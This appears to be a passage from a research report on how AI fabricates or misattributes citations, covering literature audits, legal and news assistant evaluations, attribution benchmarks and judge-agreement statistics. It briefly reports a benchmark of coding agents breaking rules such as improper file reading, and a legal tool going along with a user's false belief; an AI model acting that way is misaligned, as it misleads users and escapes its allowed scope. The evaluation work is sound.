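Searching more indexes removes fewer false alarms than multiplying their error rates suggests, because the checks are not independent. If a citation garbles a real article's title, searches in Crossref and OpenAlex will fail for the same reason. Using different kinds of evidence helps. The Lancet team compared identifiers before searching for titles, and used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles.

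The team reported a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Precision is the share of flagged items that really are faulty. At 91%, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. That rate is very low, but it depends on the team's validation. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but that considerable detail about the methods was missing. If all 500 were flagged references, sampling error alone would put the true precision somewhere between 88% and 93%.

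The trend provides a separate check on false alarms. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a stable rate of about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, and 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if every flag from 2023 was a mistake, the software was wrongly flagging only about one reference in 100,000 then. Subtracting the entire 2023 rate from the late-2025 rate would still leave more than 90% of it. False alarms can't explain the rise unless the software became much worse at handling recent papers.

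Each filter can also discard real fabrications. Three filters that each keep 80% of them would together keep only 51%. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet team's validation measured precision but not sensitivity, so nobody knows how many fabrications its filters discarded. The count of 4,046 is best read as a lower bound, and it is probably far below the true number.

### Subtracting the years before ChatGPT

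Zhao and colleagues accepted many false alarms and tried to estimate how many there were. They excluded the 18.2% of references without a title, then compared the rest with records in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Their matching rules are generous. One accepts titles that differ by up to three characters, and another accepts a pair when the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one. An invented title that starts with "Deep learning" could therefore match a real paper titled "Deep learning".

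The team checked unmatched references against Google Scholar and counted a title as existing if at least three records there contained it, even when no paper with that title could be found. The widely copied wrong title for the AugMix paper would probably pass this check, and an invented reference that several authors had copied from each other would pass too. The team chose rules that were more likely to undercount than overcount, and the upward trend remained when they varied the thresholds.

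Some real references still went unmatched. The team assumed that language models had hallucinated none of the unmatched references from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that the unmatched rate would have stayed the same without hallucinated references. They estimated, for each month, how much the rate had risen since November 2022. A regression held the mix of cited journals and conferences constant, so that a shift towards poorly indexed venues would not look like hallucination. For PubMed Central, they also dropped references to venues that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, mainly because titles from non-English journals were hard to match.

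Suppose that 0.2% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.5% do now. The estimated hallucination rate is the excess, 0.3%. The share of unmatched references that are hallucinated is

p = excess / (excess + baseline) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

About 600 of 1,000 unmatched references would be invented, but the calculation can't identify which ones. An editor couldn't act on that estimate, whereas the Lancet team's method produces a list.

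Eight students tested the estimates by searching for 100 unmatched references from each repository, without using language models. The share they judged non-existent was broadly consistent with the calculated p. This check is valuable because it doesn't rely on the assumption about the baseline, but it is fairly rough. With 100 references, a share of 50% has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%.

The assumption could fail because articles from 2025 have had less time to enter the indexes than articles from 2022, so recent reference lists may contain more real works that software cannot find. The Google Scholar search should catch many of these, and a large problem would probably have shown up in the students' sample. The estimate could also be too low, since subtraction removes any references that people were already inventing in 2022 and leaves only the increase since then.

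### What published papers can't reveal

The two audits use different rules, yet both find a sharp rise from mid-2024, which is good evidence of a trend. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but less neatly than Topaz and colleagues suggest. They note that papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, and that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023. That would put the first affected papers in mid-2023, a year before the rise. Slow adoption could explain the remaining delay, or authors may have first used chatbots for prose and only later for references.

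The team also names paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing as possible contributors. CIDRAP describes one suspicious cluster from the audit, 11 papers published in a single surgical journal in 2025 with the same two core coauthors and 15 fabricated references. Paper mills may use language models, so evidence that a mill produced a paper is not evidence that no model was involved.

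Zhao and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence that models are involved. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.44. The software they used to detect AI assistance in abstracts is imperfect, and fields differ in many other ways, but this pattern would be odd if models had nothing to do with the rise. The correlation doesn't establish where any single reference came from.

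Published papers reveal even less about which models are responsible, as *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* acknowledges. Assuming nobody checked the references, the 0.27% rate in PubMed Central could arise if a model that invents 20% of its references had supplied 1.35% of all references, or if a model that invents 2% had supplied 13.5%. To calculate a model's own rate from the published rate, someone would have to know how many references each model suggested and how many of the invented ones authors deleted.

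Journals seem to remove few hallucinated references before publication. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Comparisons between types of paper also need to account for how many references each type contains. In the Lancet study, review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000 papers. Review articles usually cite more sources, though, and if their reference lists are 57% longer, the rate per reference could be about the same.

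Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit treats every fabricated reference alike, whether or not the paper's conclusions depend on it. This is a fair criticism if the count is used to measure harm. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to the topic and credited to real urologists. That is worse than a single stray reference in an introduction. Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased citations of real work the bigger problem, and neither audit looked for those.

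### Legal research tools

In an audit of a product, researchers put the questions to the system themselves, so they know which system produced each answer. They can also read each answer and compare it with the sources. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) audited legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies behind two leading legal databases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The tools retrieve documents from a legal database and pass them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

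*Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. The researchers wrote and registered the questions before the evaluation, so they could not pick them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They reviewed the answers by hand. The legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, less often than GPT-4, and Westlaw's rate was nearly twice that of the other two. With around 200 questions, 95% intervals for 17% and 33% would be roughly 12% to 23% and 27% to 40%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

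These are not rates of faulty attribution, though. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. In one example, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, which is a fabricated attribution. In another, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* did set out that standard, so the error is about the current state of the law. Ask Practical Law AI went along with a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, which is a plain factual error. (The Lexis and Practical Law examples came from trial runs, and the published rates leave them out.)

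The rates also depend on whether incomplete answers, which include refusals and answers without proper citations, are counted. Across all questions, Practical Law's hallucination rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of Practical Law's answers were incomplete, while Lexis answered 65% of questions accurately. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis's answers were hallucinated, compared with more than 40% for Practical Law and 44% for Westlaw.

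The study tested products as they were in the first half of 2024, using questions the team designed to expose weaknesses, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a typical query fails today. They did show that the advertising of the time was false, because even a fairly low hallucination rate on hard questions is incompatible with a promise of no hallucinations.

### News assistants

Broadcasters have run the largest audits in which people grade the answers. The BBC evaluated AI assistants in early 2025, then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, for a larger evaluation published that October. The EBU's campaigners still relied on the October evaluation in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported its main results. Of the answers tested, 45% had at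 least one significant issue, 31% had problems with sourcing and 20% had problems with accuracy.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. They assessed each answer's accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context.

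Journalists are well placed to spot altered quotations, particularly from their own newsroom's reporting. In the Portuguese part of the study, the broadcaster RTP found invented links and false quotations. It also found that Perplexity had wrongly stated that RTP had published nothing about Elon Musk and accusations of a Nazi salute. The BBC's earlier evaluation also found fabricated or misattributed quotes, according to Daily Maverick's *You deserve the truth, not AI's interpretation of it* (2025), an opinion piece written on behalf of broadcasters and publishers.

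But the 31% with sourcing problems includes answers that gave no source at all, so it is not the share with faulty attributions, let alone invented quotations. A missing source is a failing in a news product, but it is not a wrong attribution. The 45% is broader still, because an accurate, well-sourced answer could fail for lack of context.

This way of assigning graders also makes it difficult to compare countries. RTP found significant problems in 44% of the answers it graded, close to the overall 45%. If another broadcaster had reported 60%, the assistants could have handled its language badly, or its journalists could have had a lower threshold for calling a problem significant. To distinguish these explanations, journalists from different newsrooms would have to grade some of the same answers. Comparing assistants is easier, as long as each journalist grades all four, because a strict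 grader then marks all of them down. Journalists who can see which assistant wrote an answer may still favor one.

Gemini's answers had significant issues 76% of the time, mostly because of poor sourcing, and this raised the overall rate to 45%. If the four assistants contributed equal numbers of answers, the average for the other three was about 35%, so the overall rate doesn't describe Gemini or its competitors very well.

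The two editions don't establish a trend. The share of answers with serious problems fell from about half in the BBC's evaluation to 45% in the October study, but the October study added many languages and newsrooms. Its assistants also refused no questions, whereas some had refused in the BBC's evaluation. An assistant that stops refusing will attempt questions it used to avoid, so its error rate per answer can rise even if it is no worse at the questions it already answered.

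## Benchmarks that test whether the source says what is credited to it

The journalists in the broadcasters' evaluation could compare answers with reporting they knew well. Few people can do this for thousands of answers on law, medicine or physics, so researchers have built benchmarks in which software checks answers against the sources. Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that it exists, which only requires matching a title or number to a record. The software has to identify the claim, find the relevant passage, and determine whether that passage is enough to support the claim.

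### Why support is harder to grade than existence

One sentence can contain several claims. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. But the paper calls for answers that don't change over time. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim records a failure rate of 100%, while a grader who splits it into two claims records 50%.

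Finding the supporting passage can be just as hard. It may be in a table or a footnote halfway through a PDF, and a grader who misses it can easily conclude that it isn't there. One model cited a review article for a claim about how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare decay. SAFE, an earlier checking program that reads only the snippets in search results, rejected the claim. Fan and colleagues' judge fetched the full article and found the support.

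Partial support is the hardest problem because it has no obvious right answer. Another model credited Carol Dweck's 2006 book on mindset with advice to guide struggling students through questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The advice is a fair paraphrase of the book, but the sample questions aren't in it. Fan and colleagues' judge failed the claim, while a second judge and the human annotators passed it. The two annotators disagreed on 7.5% of such verdicts, mostly because one required the source to use the claim's own terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

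### The attribution criterion

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a criterion called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets it if a reader of the sources the system identified would agree that, according to those sources, the statement is true. Human annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, since nobody can check "it opened in 1889" without knowing what "it" is. If they can, they then decide whether the sources support everything in the statement. Rashkin and colleagues tried this on conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. A statement that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake meets the criterion, because annotators judge only whether the sources support the statement.

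### Citation recall and precision

Human annotation is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues automated a similar test in the ALCE benchmark (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023). A model answers questions from supplied passages and cites them by number. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, then judges the citations.

Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own but the other cited passages together do.

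Suppose that a model writes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and attaches four citations, to passages A to D.

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889 and is 330 meters tall. | A gives the date, B the height | yes | A and B |
| It took about two years to build and cost 7.8 million francs. | C gives only the building time | no | none |
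| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | D gives all of this | yes | D |

citation recall = 2/3 = 67%

citation precision = 3/4 = 75%

Many papers combine the two into a single score, F1, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67) = 0.71

Passages A and C each support half of the sentence they are cited for, but only A counts, because B supports the other half of A's sentence. A model could raise its recall by citing every passage after every sentence, so precision is needed too. If the third sentence also cited a passage about the Paris Metro, recall would stay at 67% and precision would fall to 60%. A model that writes one safe, well-cited sentence scores 100% on both, so researchers also report correctness, the share of expected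 facts that an answer contains, as in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024).

Neither score converts directly into a rate of faulty attributions. One minus the recall is 33% here, but that figure also counts sentences without citations, which attribute nothing.

Citation precision depends heavily on how the scoring rule treats citations that only partly support a claim. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers with ALCE's rule and with its own. Switching from ALCE's rule to the paper's raises GPT-3.5's precision from 40% to 72%, but its recall only from 24% to 26%. In the same group of seven models, Llama 2 7B falls from the highest precision to the second lowest, and Llama 3 8B rises from second lowest to highest. According to human labels, about a third of the citations that ALCE's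 rule flagged as irrelevant were relevant, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the entailment model's inability to detect partial support.

### HalluHard

ALCE supplies the passages, so models have little opportunity to invent a source. HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, leaves models to come up with their own sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns.

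In each of the three fields with citations, the benchmark uses 100 conversations and samples five claims per answer, up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. An extractor model picks out claims that come with a citation and ignores hedges and bare references. A planner model runs up to five rounds of web searches and chooses which pages and PDFs to download in full. Because these texts are long, the software keeps only the blocks most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words in total, so it can still lose the passage that matters. A judge based on GPT-5-mini then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source contains the content. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web takes over. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

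The judge's instructions are strict. For legal claims, they require every detail of a reference to match and the source to support the whole description. The judge rejected one physics reference because the article ended on page 645 and the model had written 644. The HalluHard rate therefore includes some bibliographic errors that are not faulty attributions.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, 30.2%, down from 60.0% without search. The paper's list of contributions also gives about 30% for GPT-5.2, but its results table gives 38.2% with search and step-by-step reasoning. These averages include programming, where the judge checks for invented software packages and functions and scores each answer as a whole. Without programming, the rates are 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT-5.2, so the gap in attribution is about twice as large as the gap in the overall averages.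 Both models are now about a year old.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. The two overlap because a claim that fails on reference normally fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference was right but whose source lacked the content.

| Research questions | All hallucinated claims | Reference wrong | Reference right, content missing | Content missing, as a share of right references |
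|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but reduced content errors much less. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference went beyond what the source says. Checking only the references, even perfectly, would have caught 24% of Opus's hallucinated claims and 12% of GPT-5.2's.

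Opus's advantage may partly reflect its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open. An encyclopedia entry a model has read is much easier to report accurately than a paper it has seen only in a search result.

Rates in the three cited fields rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because they tend to ask for more detail.

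The researchers also asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure papers and artworks and others about invented ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. An obscure item may appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, which would also help explain why a model can name a real paper but get its contents wrong.

### CiteVQA

A reader given a correct reference to a 40-page document still has to find the relevant passage, so *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can point to it. Its 1,897 questions cover 711 PDFs in English and Chinese. The model sees the pages as images and returns an answer along with the coordinates of a box around each supporting paragraph, table or figure.

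The researchers tested which elements an answer needs by hiding each candidate element in turn and asking a strong model the question again. They labelled an element crucial if the model failed without it. They discarded questions with no crucial element, which probably removed many cases where a document gives the answer in two places.

The main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, credits a response only if

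answer score ≥ 4 and (relevance score ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A judge assigns two scores from 0 to 5, one for the answer and one for relevance. Recall here is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match. A match requires the overlap to be at least half the area that the two boxes cover together.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 86, 87 and 86 out of 100 for answer quality, but their Strict Attributed Accuracy was 76.0, 59.0 and 17.5. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5 on Strict Attributed Accuracy.

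*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which reuses the single-document part of the benchmark, reports the share of correct answers with wrong evidence. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and 60 of those 80 also cite appropriate evidence, the share is 20/80, or 25%. Subtracting the strict score from the answer score does not give this share, because the answer score is an average of partial marks.

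Models may do badly on CiteVQA because they find the right evidence but are poor at producing its coordinates. Ma and colleagues checked this by sorting the failures. Between 35% and 52%, depending on the model, involved a wrong page or element, only 1% to 5% involved an imprecise box, and the rest were wrong answers. Slightly misplaced boxes are therefore not the main cause, but badly misplaced ones still could be, since they can land on another element or on nothing. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but some of its boxes were blank or cut off the text.

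The models used to build and grade the test may also affect the scores. Qwen3-VL-235B is the judge, so it graded its own responses. Gemini 3 Flash helped assemble the evidence, and Gemini models got the two top scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be better at citing, which is plausible, but Gemini models may also tend to select the same passages as each other. The relevance score reduces any resulting advantage by crediting good evidence outside the crucial elements. It probably accounts for much of GPT-5.4's 59.0, since that model's boxes matched only 31% of crucial elements on average.

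The test is already hard to repeat exactly because the benchmark distributes links to the PDFs instead of copies. The follow-up study had to drop questions because some documents had disappeared or changed.

### Matching quotations

An invented quotation is easier to detect than an invented finding because software can search the source for the quoted words, without needing a judge. The search can ignore differences in capital letters, quotation marks and line breaks. Searching the text of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* this way would have exposed the invented holding in the court filing.

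Accepting near matches allows for the small errors that text extracted from a PDF often contains, but it can also let through a quotation whose meaning has been reversed. Suppose a study says "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over 65" and a model quotes it without the "not". The quotation has lost 4 of 53 characters, including a space, so its similarity to the original is 1 − 4/53 = 0.92. That would pass the threshold of 0.9 that Xu and colleagues use for titles.

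Software that looks for an exact match will miss a quotation honestly shortened with an ellipsis, because the shortened version doesn't appear in the source as a continuous string. The software can instead split the quotation at the ellipsis and look for the pieces in the right order. But it would then also accept "The drug did ... reduce mortality in patients over 65" when the source says "did not reduce". A person or a judge model therefore has to read the omitted text.

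A paraphrase inside quotation marks should fail the test, and some of the altered quotations in Rosenbaum's book may have been paraphrases. A paraphrase without quotation marks can't be checked by searching for an exact string, so the test has to check whether the source supports it. As with citations, a study should report how many quotations each model gave as well as how many it invented.

String matching fails on translated quotations. "I think, therefore I am" appears nowhere in the French text of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*, which has "je pense, donc je suis". A multilingual benchmark that relied on string matching would therefore count accurate translations as fabrications. A fair test would ask the model for the original wording, search for that, and grade the translation separately.

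A match can also mislead. In court opinions, judges summarize arguments they go on to reject, so a sentence may appear word for word in an opinion without being the court's view. If a quotation is credited to a speaker but not to a specific article, interview or book, there is no definite text to search.

### What a good score can hide

Each of these measures can give a good score to a response with obvious faults.

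| Measure | Faults that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Citation recall | useless citations next to a sufficient one |
| Citation precision | sentences that cite nothing |
| HalluHard's rate | uncited claims, and a larger number of faulty claims in longer answers |
| Strict Attributed Accuracy | irrelevant boxes next to the right ones |
| Quotation matching | reversed meaning, the wrong speaker, and any faulty claim outside quotation marks |

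The measures also give little evidence of whether the model relied on the source it cites. A model may produce the Eiffel Tower's opening date from its training, then search for a page that agrees and cite that page. The attribution is correct because the page gives the date, but the model didn't get its answer from there.

Fan and colleagues treat a verified quotation as evidence that a model is drawing on the cited document. They write that they require verbatim quotations for this reason, but in their published prompt for legal questions they ask only for precise citations. A quotation is some evidence that the model relied on the document, but a model with web search can add one after choosing its answer, and a model without search may have learned a famous passage from another text that quotes it.

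CiteVQA comes closer to showing where models get their answers. Ma and colleagues removed questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without seeing the document, which limits answers from memory, though other models may remember more. When they gave four models only the relevant document instead of several, the models' answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points. The models evidently use the documents, but the higher scores don't show which passage led to which answer. The hiding procedure does test individual passages, but only for the model that helped build the benchmark.

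Researchers could test whether a model relies on the passage it cites by changing the passage and asking the model again. If a report gives a town's population as 41,200 and the researchers change it to 43,700, a model that relies on the report should give the new figure. Deleting the passage would be less informative, because a model that had relied on it might turn to another source. The new figure also has to be believable, since a model might read an absurd one and reject it.

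A reader who only wants to verify a claim just needs the cited source to support it. Whether the model relied on that source matters more when sources change. If a legal research tool answers from memory and adds citations afterwards, updating its database may not correct its answers.

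## Studies that compare judges with human labels

HalluHard, CiteVQA and many other benchmarks publish a judge's verdicts, so readers need to know how often that judge is wrong. Researchers usually compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample and summarize the result in a single number, most often Cohen's kappa. That number depends on the judge, but also on which items people graded and how many faults they noticed.

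### Kappa from a real table

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers. BibTeX is a format that stores a reference as separate fields, such as author, year and DOI. They labelled 94% of the fields with fixed rules and the rest with a judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The judge labelled a wrong value partly correct if it overlapped with the true one, substituted if it clearly came from another paper, and fabricated otherwise. Most of these errors are bibliographic errors, not fabricated attributions, but the study gives the full comparison between the judge and a human annotator, who relabelled 521 fields.

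| Judge's label | Human: fabricated | Human: partly correct | Human: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Partly correct | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| Substituted | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The two agree on the diagonal, which holds 98 + 252 + 69 = 419 fields, or 80.4%. Kappa's correction for chance depends on how often each of them used each label. The judge chose "fabricated" for 30.3% of fields and the annotator for 21.5%, so unrelated labels would coincide on "fabricated" for 0.303 × 0.215 = 6.5% of fields. The same calculation gives 30.5% for "partly correct" and 3.5% for "substituted", and the three add up to a chance agreement of 40.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters covered:

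κ = (0.804 − 0.405) / (1 − 0.405) = 0.67

Entry type and DOI account for 66 of the 102 disagreements. The entry type records whether a work is an article, a conference paper or something else. The judge called all 39 wrong entry types in the sample fabricated, while the annotator called 37 of them partly correct, reasoning that "misc" is an imprecise label for an article, not an invented one. The DOI accounts for 29 disagreements. Many papers have one DOI for the preprint and another for the published version, and the judge tended to treat the preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute all 29 to this pattern, but the table contains only 16 fields that the judge called substituted and the annotator called partly correct, so at least 13 must have another explanation.

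Kappa rises to 0.77 when the entry type is excluded and to 0.84 when both fields are excluded. These figures help locate the problem, but they describe the judge's performance only on the easier fields. A better remedy would be to tell the judge how to treat related entry types and run it again.

The judge tends to err by labelling fields fabricated, which it did 158 times against the annotator's 112. Entry types make up roughly a quarter of the fields labelled fabricated in the main experiment. If the annotator is right about entry types, the share of fabricated fields would fall from 1.8% to about 1.4%. Overall accuracy would stay at 83.6%, because all three labels count as errors.

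The comparison also leaves out the fields that the rules settled before the judge ran, so the judge's kappa does not measure errors in that step. The rules accept an author list if the first author's surname matches. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy on that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, a far larger change than the judge's mistakes could cause.

### Why kappa falls when faults are rare

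In the same study, the judge and the annotator agreed on 97% of titles but only 82% of page numbers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nevertheless lower for titles (0.54) than for page numbers (0.67). Nearly all the disputed titles were partly correct, so two raters would have agreed on most of them by chance.

A simpler example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two raters each grade 100 attributions. They both pass 90, both flag 2, and disagree on 8, with each rater flagging 4 of those. Each has flagged 6% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and

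κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Suppose that in a second sample they both pass 46 items, both flag 46, and again disagree on 8. Agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84. Each disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.09 in the first sample and 0.02 in the second.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox, and researchers often cite it to excuse a low kappa, sometimes fairly. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports some tasks in which the annotators agreed on almost everything, yet kappa was exactly zero because one of them had used a single label throughout. The judge's entry types in the BibTeX study also have a kappa of zero for the same reason, but there the raters agreed on only 2 of 39 items.

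A low kappa can also reflect a real failure by the judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that one judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rarer violations. It attributes the negative values largely to the paradox. But kappa is negative only when the raters agree less often than chance predicts. If a judge and a person each flag two items out of 100 with no overlap, kappa is −0.02, and they agree on 96% of the items even though the judge missed both violations the person found.

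### Alternatives to kappa

The obvious remedy is to look at the flagged items separately. In the example with rare faults, at least one rater flagged 10 items, and both flagged 2 of them, so flag agreement is 2/10 = 0.20. A related measure, positive agreement, counts each joint flag twice, once for each rater:

positive agreement = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 8) = 0.33

Negative agreement is the same measure for passes, 180/188 = 0.96. These class-specific measures show that the raters agree far less about faults than about passes. Neither measure corrects for chance, so when most items are faulty, raters who flag nearly everything will have high positive agreement.

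Other coefficients keep kappa's formula but change the estimate of chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026) describe the main options in *Multi-Label Agreement*. If p is the share of flags among all the verdicts of both raters, Gwet's AC1 uses 2p(1 − p) as chance agreement. With p = 0.06 and observed agreement of 0.92, chance agreement is 0.113 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. PABAK, a simpler coefficient, fixes chance agreement at 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were paired at random. It can handle missing labels, more than two raters and degrees of disagreement, but with two raters and two labels it is close to kappa.

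| | Faults rare (90 + 2 + 8) | Balanced (46 + 46 + 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Flag agreement | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Positive agreement | 0.33 | 0.92 |

AC1 has become a common choice for skewed labels. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a legal study that deals with hallucinated citations, uses a version of AC1 for graded scales because kappa can vary widely when nearly all ratings fall in one category. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample. AC1's chance term depends on how often raters use each label, since its formula contains p, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes the term as independent of those frequencies.

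The main argument against AC1 is that it can be high for raters who are guessing. Suppose two raters each flag 6% of items at random. They will agree on about 88.7% of items. Their kappa is zero on average, as it should be, but their AC1 is about 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the raters in the table. Menzner and Leidner report a related objection by Vach and Gerke, that AC1 measures something different from kappa and so can't be treated as a corrected version of it. AC1 on its own is therefore a poor choice for attributions, where the purpose is to find the faulty ones.

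Agreement on sound items is not always trivial. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers checking a list of possible defects, most of which are absent. Confirming that a defect is absent takes work, and so does opening a source and confirming that it supports a claim. A study that reports the four counts behind its coefficient lets readers calculate whichever measure suits their purpose. Researchers who emphasize one coefficient should choose it before seeing the results, as Menzner and Leidner recommend.

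### Verbal labels and intervals

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which has two models label research papers, gives the usual version, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. The raters in the table range from "fair" to "almost perfect" on this scale, although all have the same number of disagreements. Authors also apply the words inconsistently. Rao and Callison-Burch describe their 0.67 as below the usual benchmark of 0.70 for substantial agreement, although it is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale. Even "almost perfect" agreement doesn't make a judge's raw verdicts safe for significance tests, since the judge's few errors may fall mostly on one of the models being compared.

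An interval is more informative than an adjective. A rough standard error for kappa is

√(agreement × (1 − agreement) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the BibTeX table, the standard error is √(0.804 × 0.196 / 521) / 0.595 = 0.029. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.73. The formula assumes that chance agreement is known and the items are independent, so it is unreliable when flags are few. For the 100 attributions with rare faults, it gives an interval of −0.18 to 0.76.

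The bootstrap usually works better. It draws 100 items with replacement from the original 100, keeping each item's two verdicts together, then recalculates kappa and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval, here about −0.05 to 0.65. It is still very wide because kappa depends heavily on the only two items that both verdicts flagged. If the original sample was stratified, the bootstrap should resample within each stratum, as in *Whose Safety?*. If several citations came from one answer, it should draw whole answers instead of individual citations.

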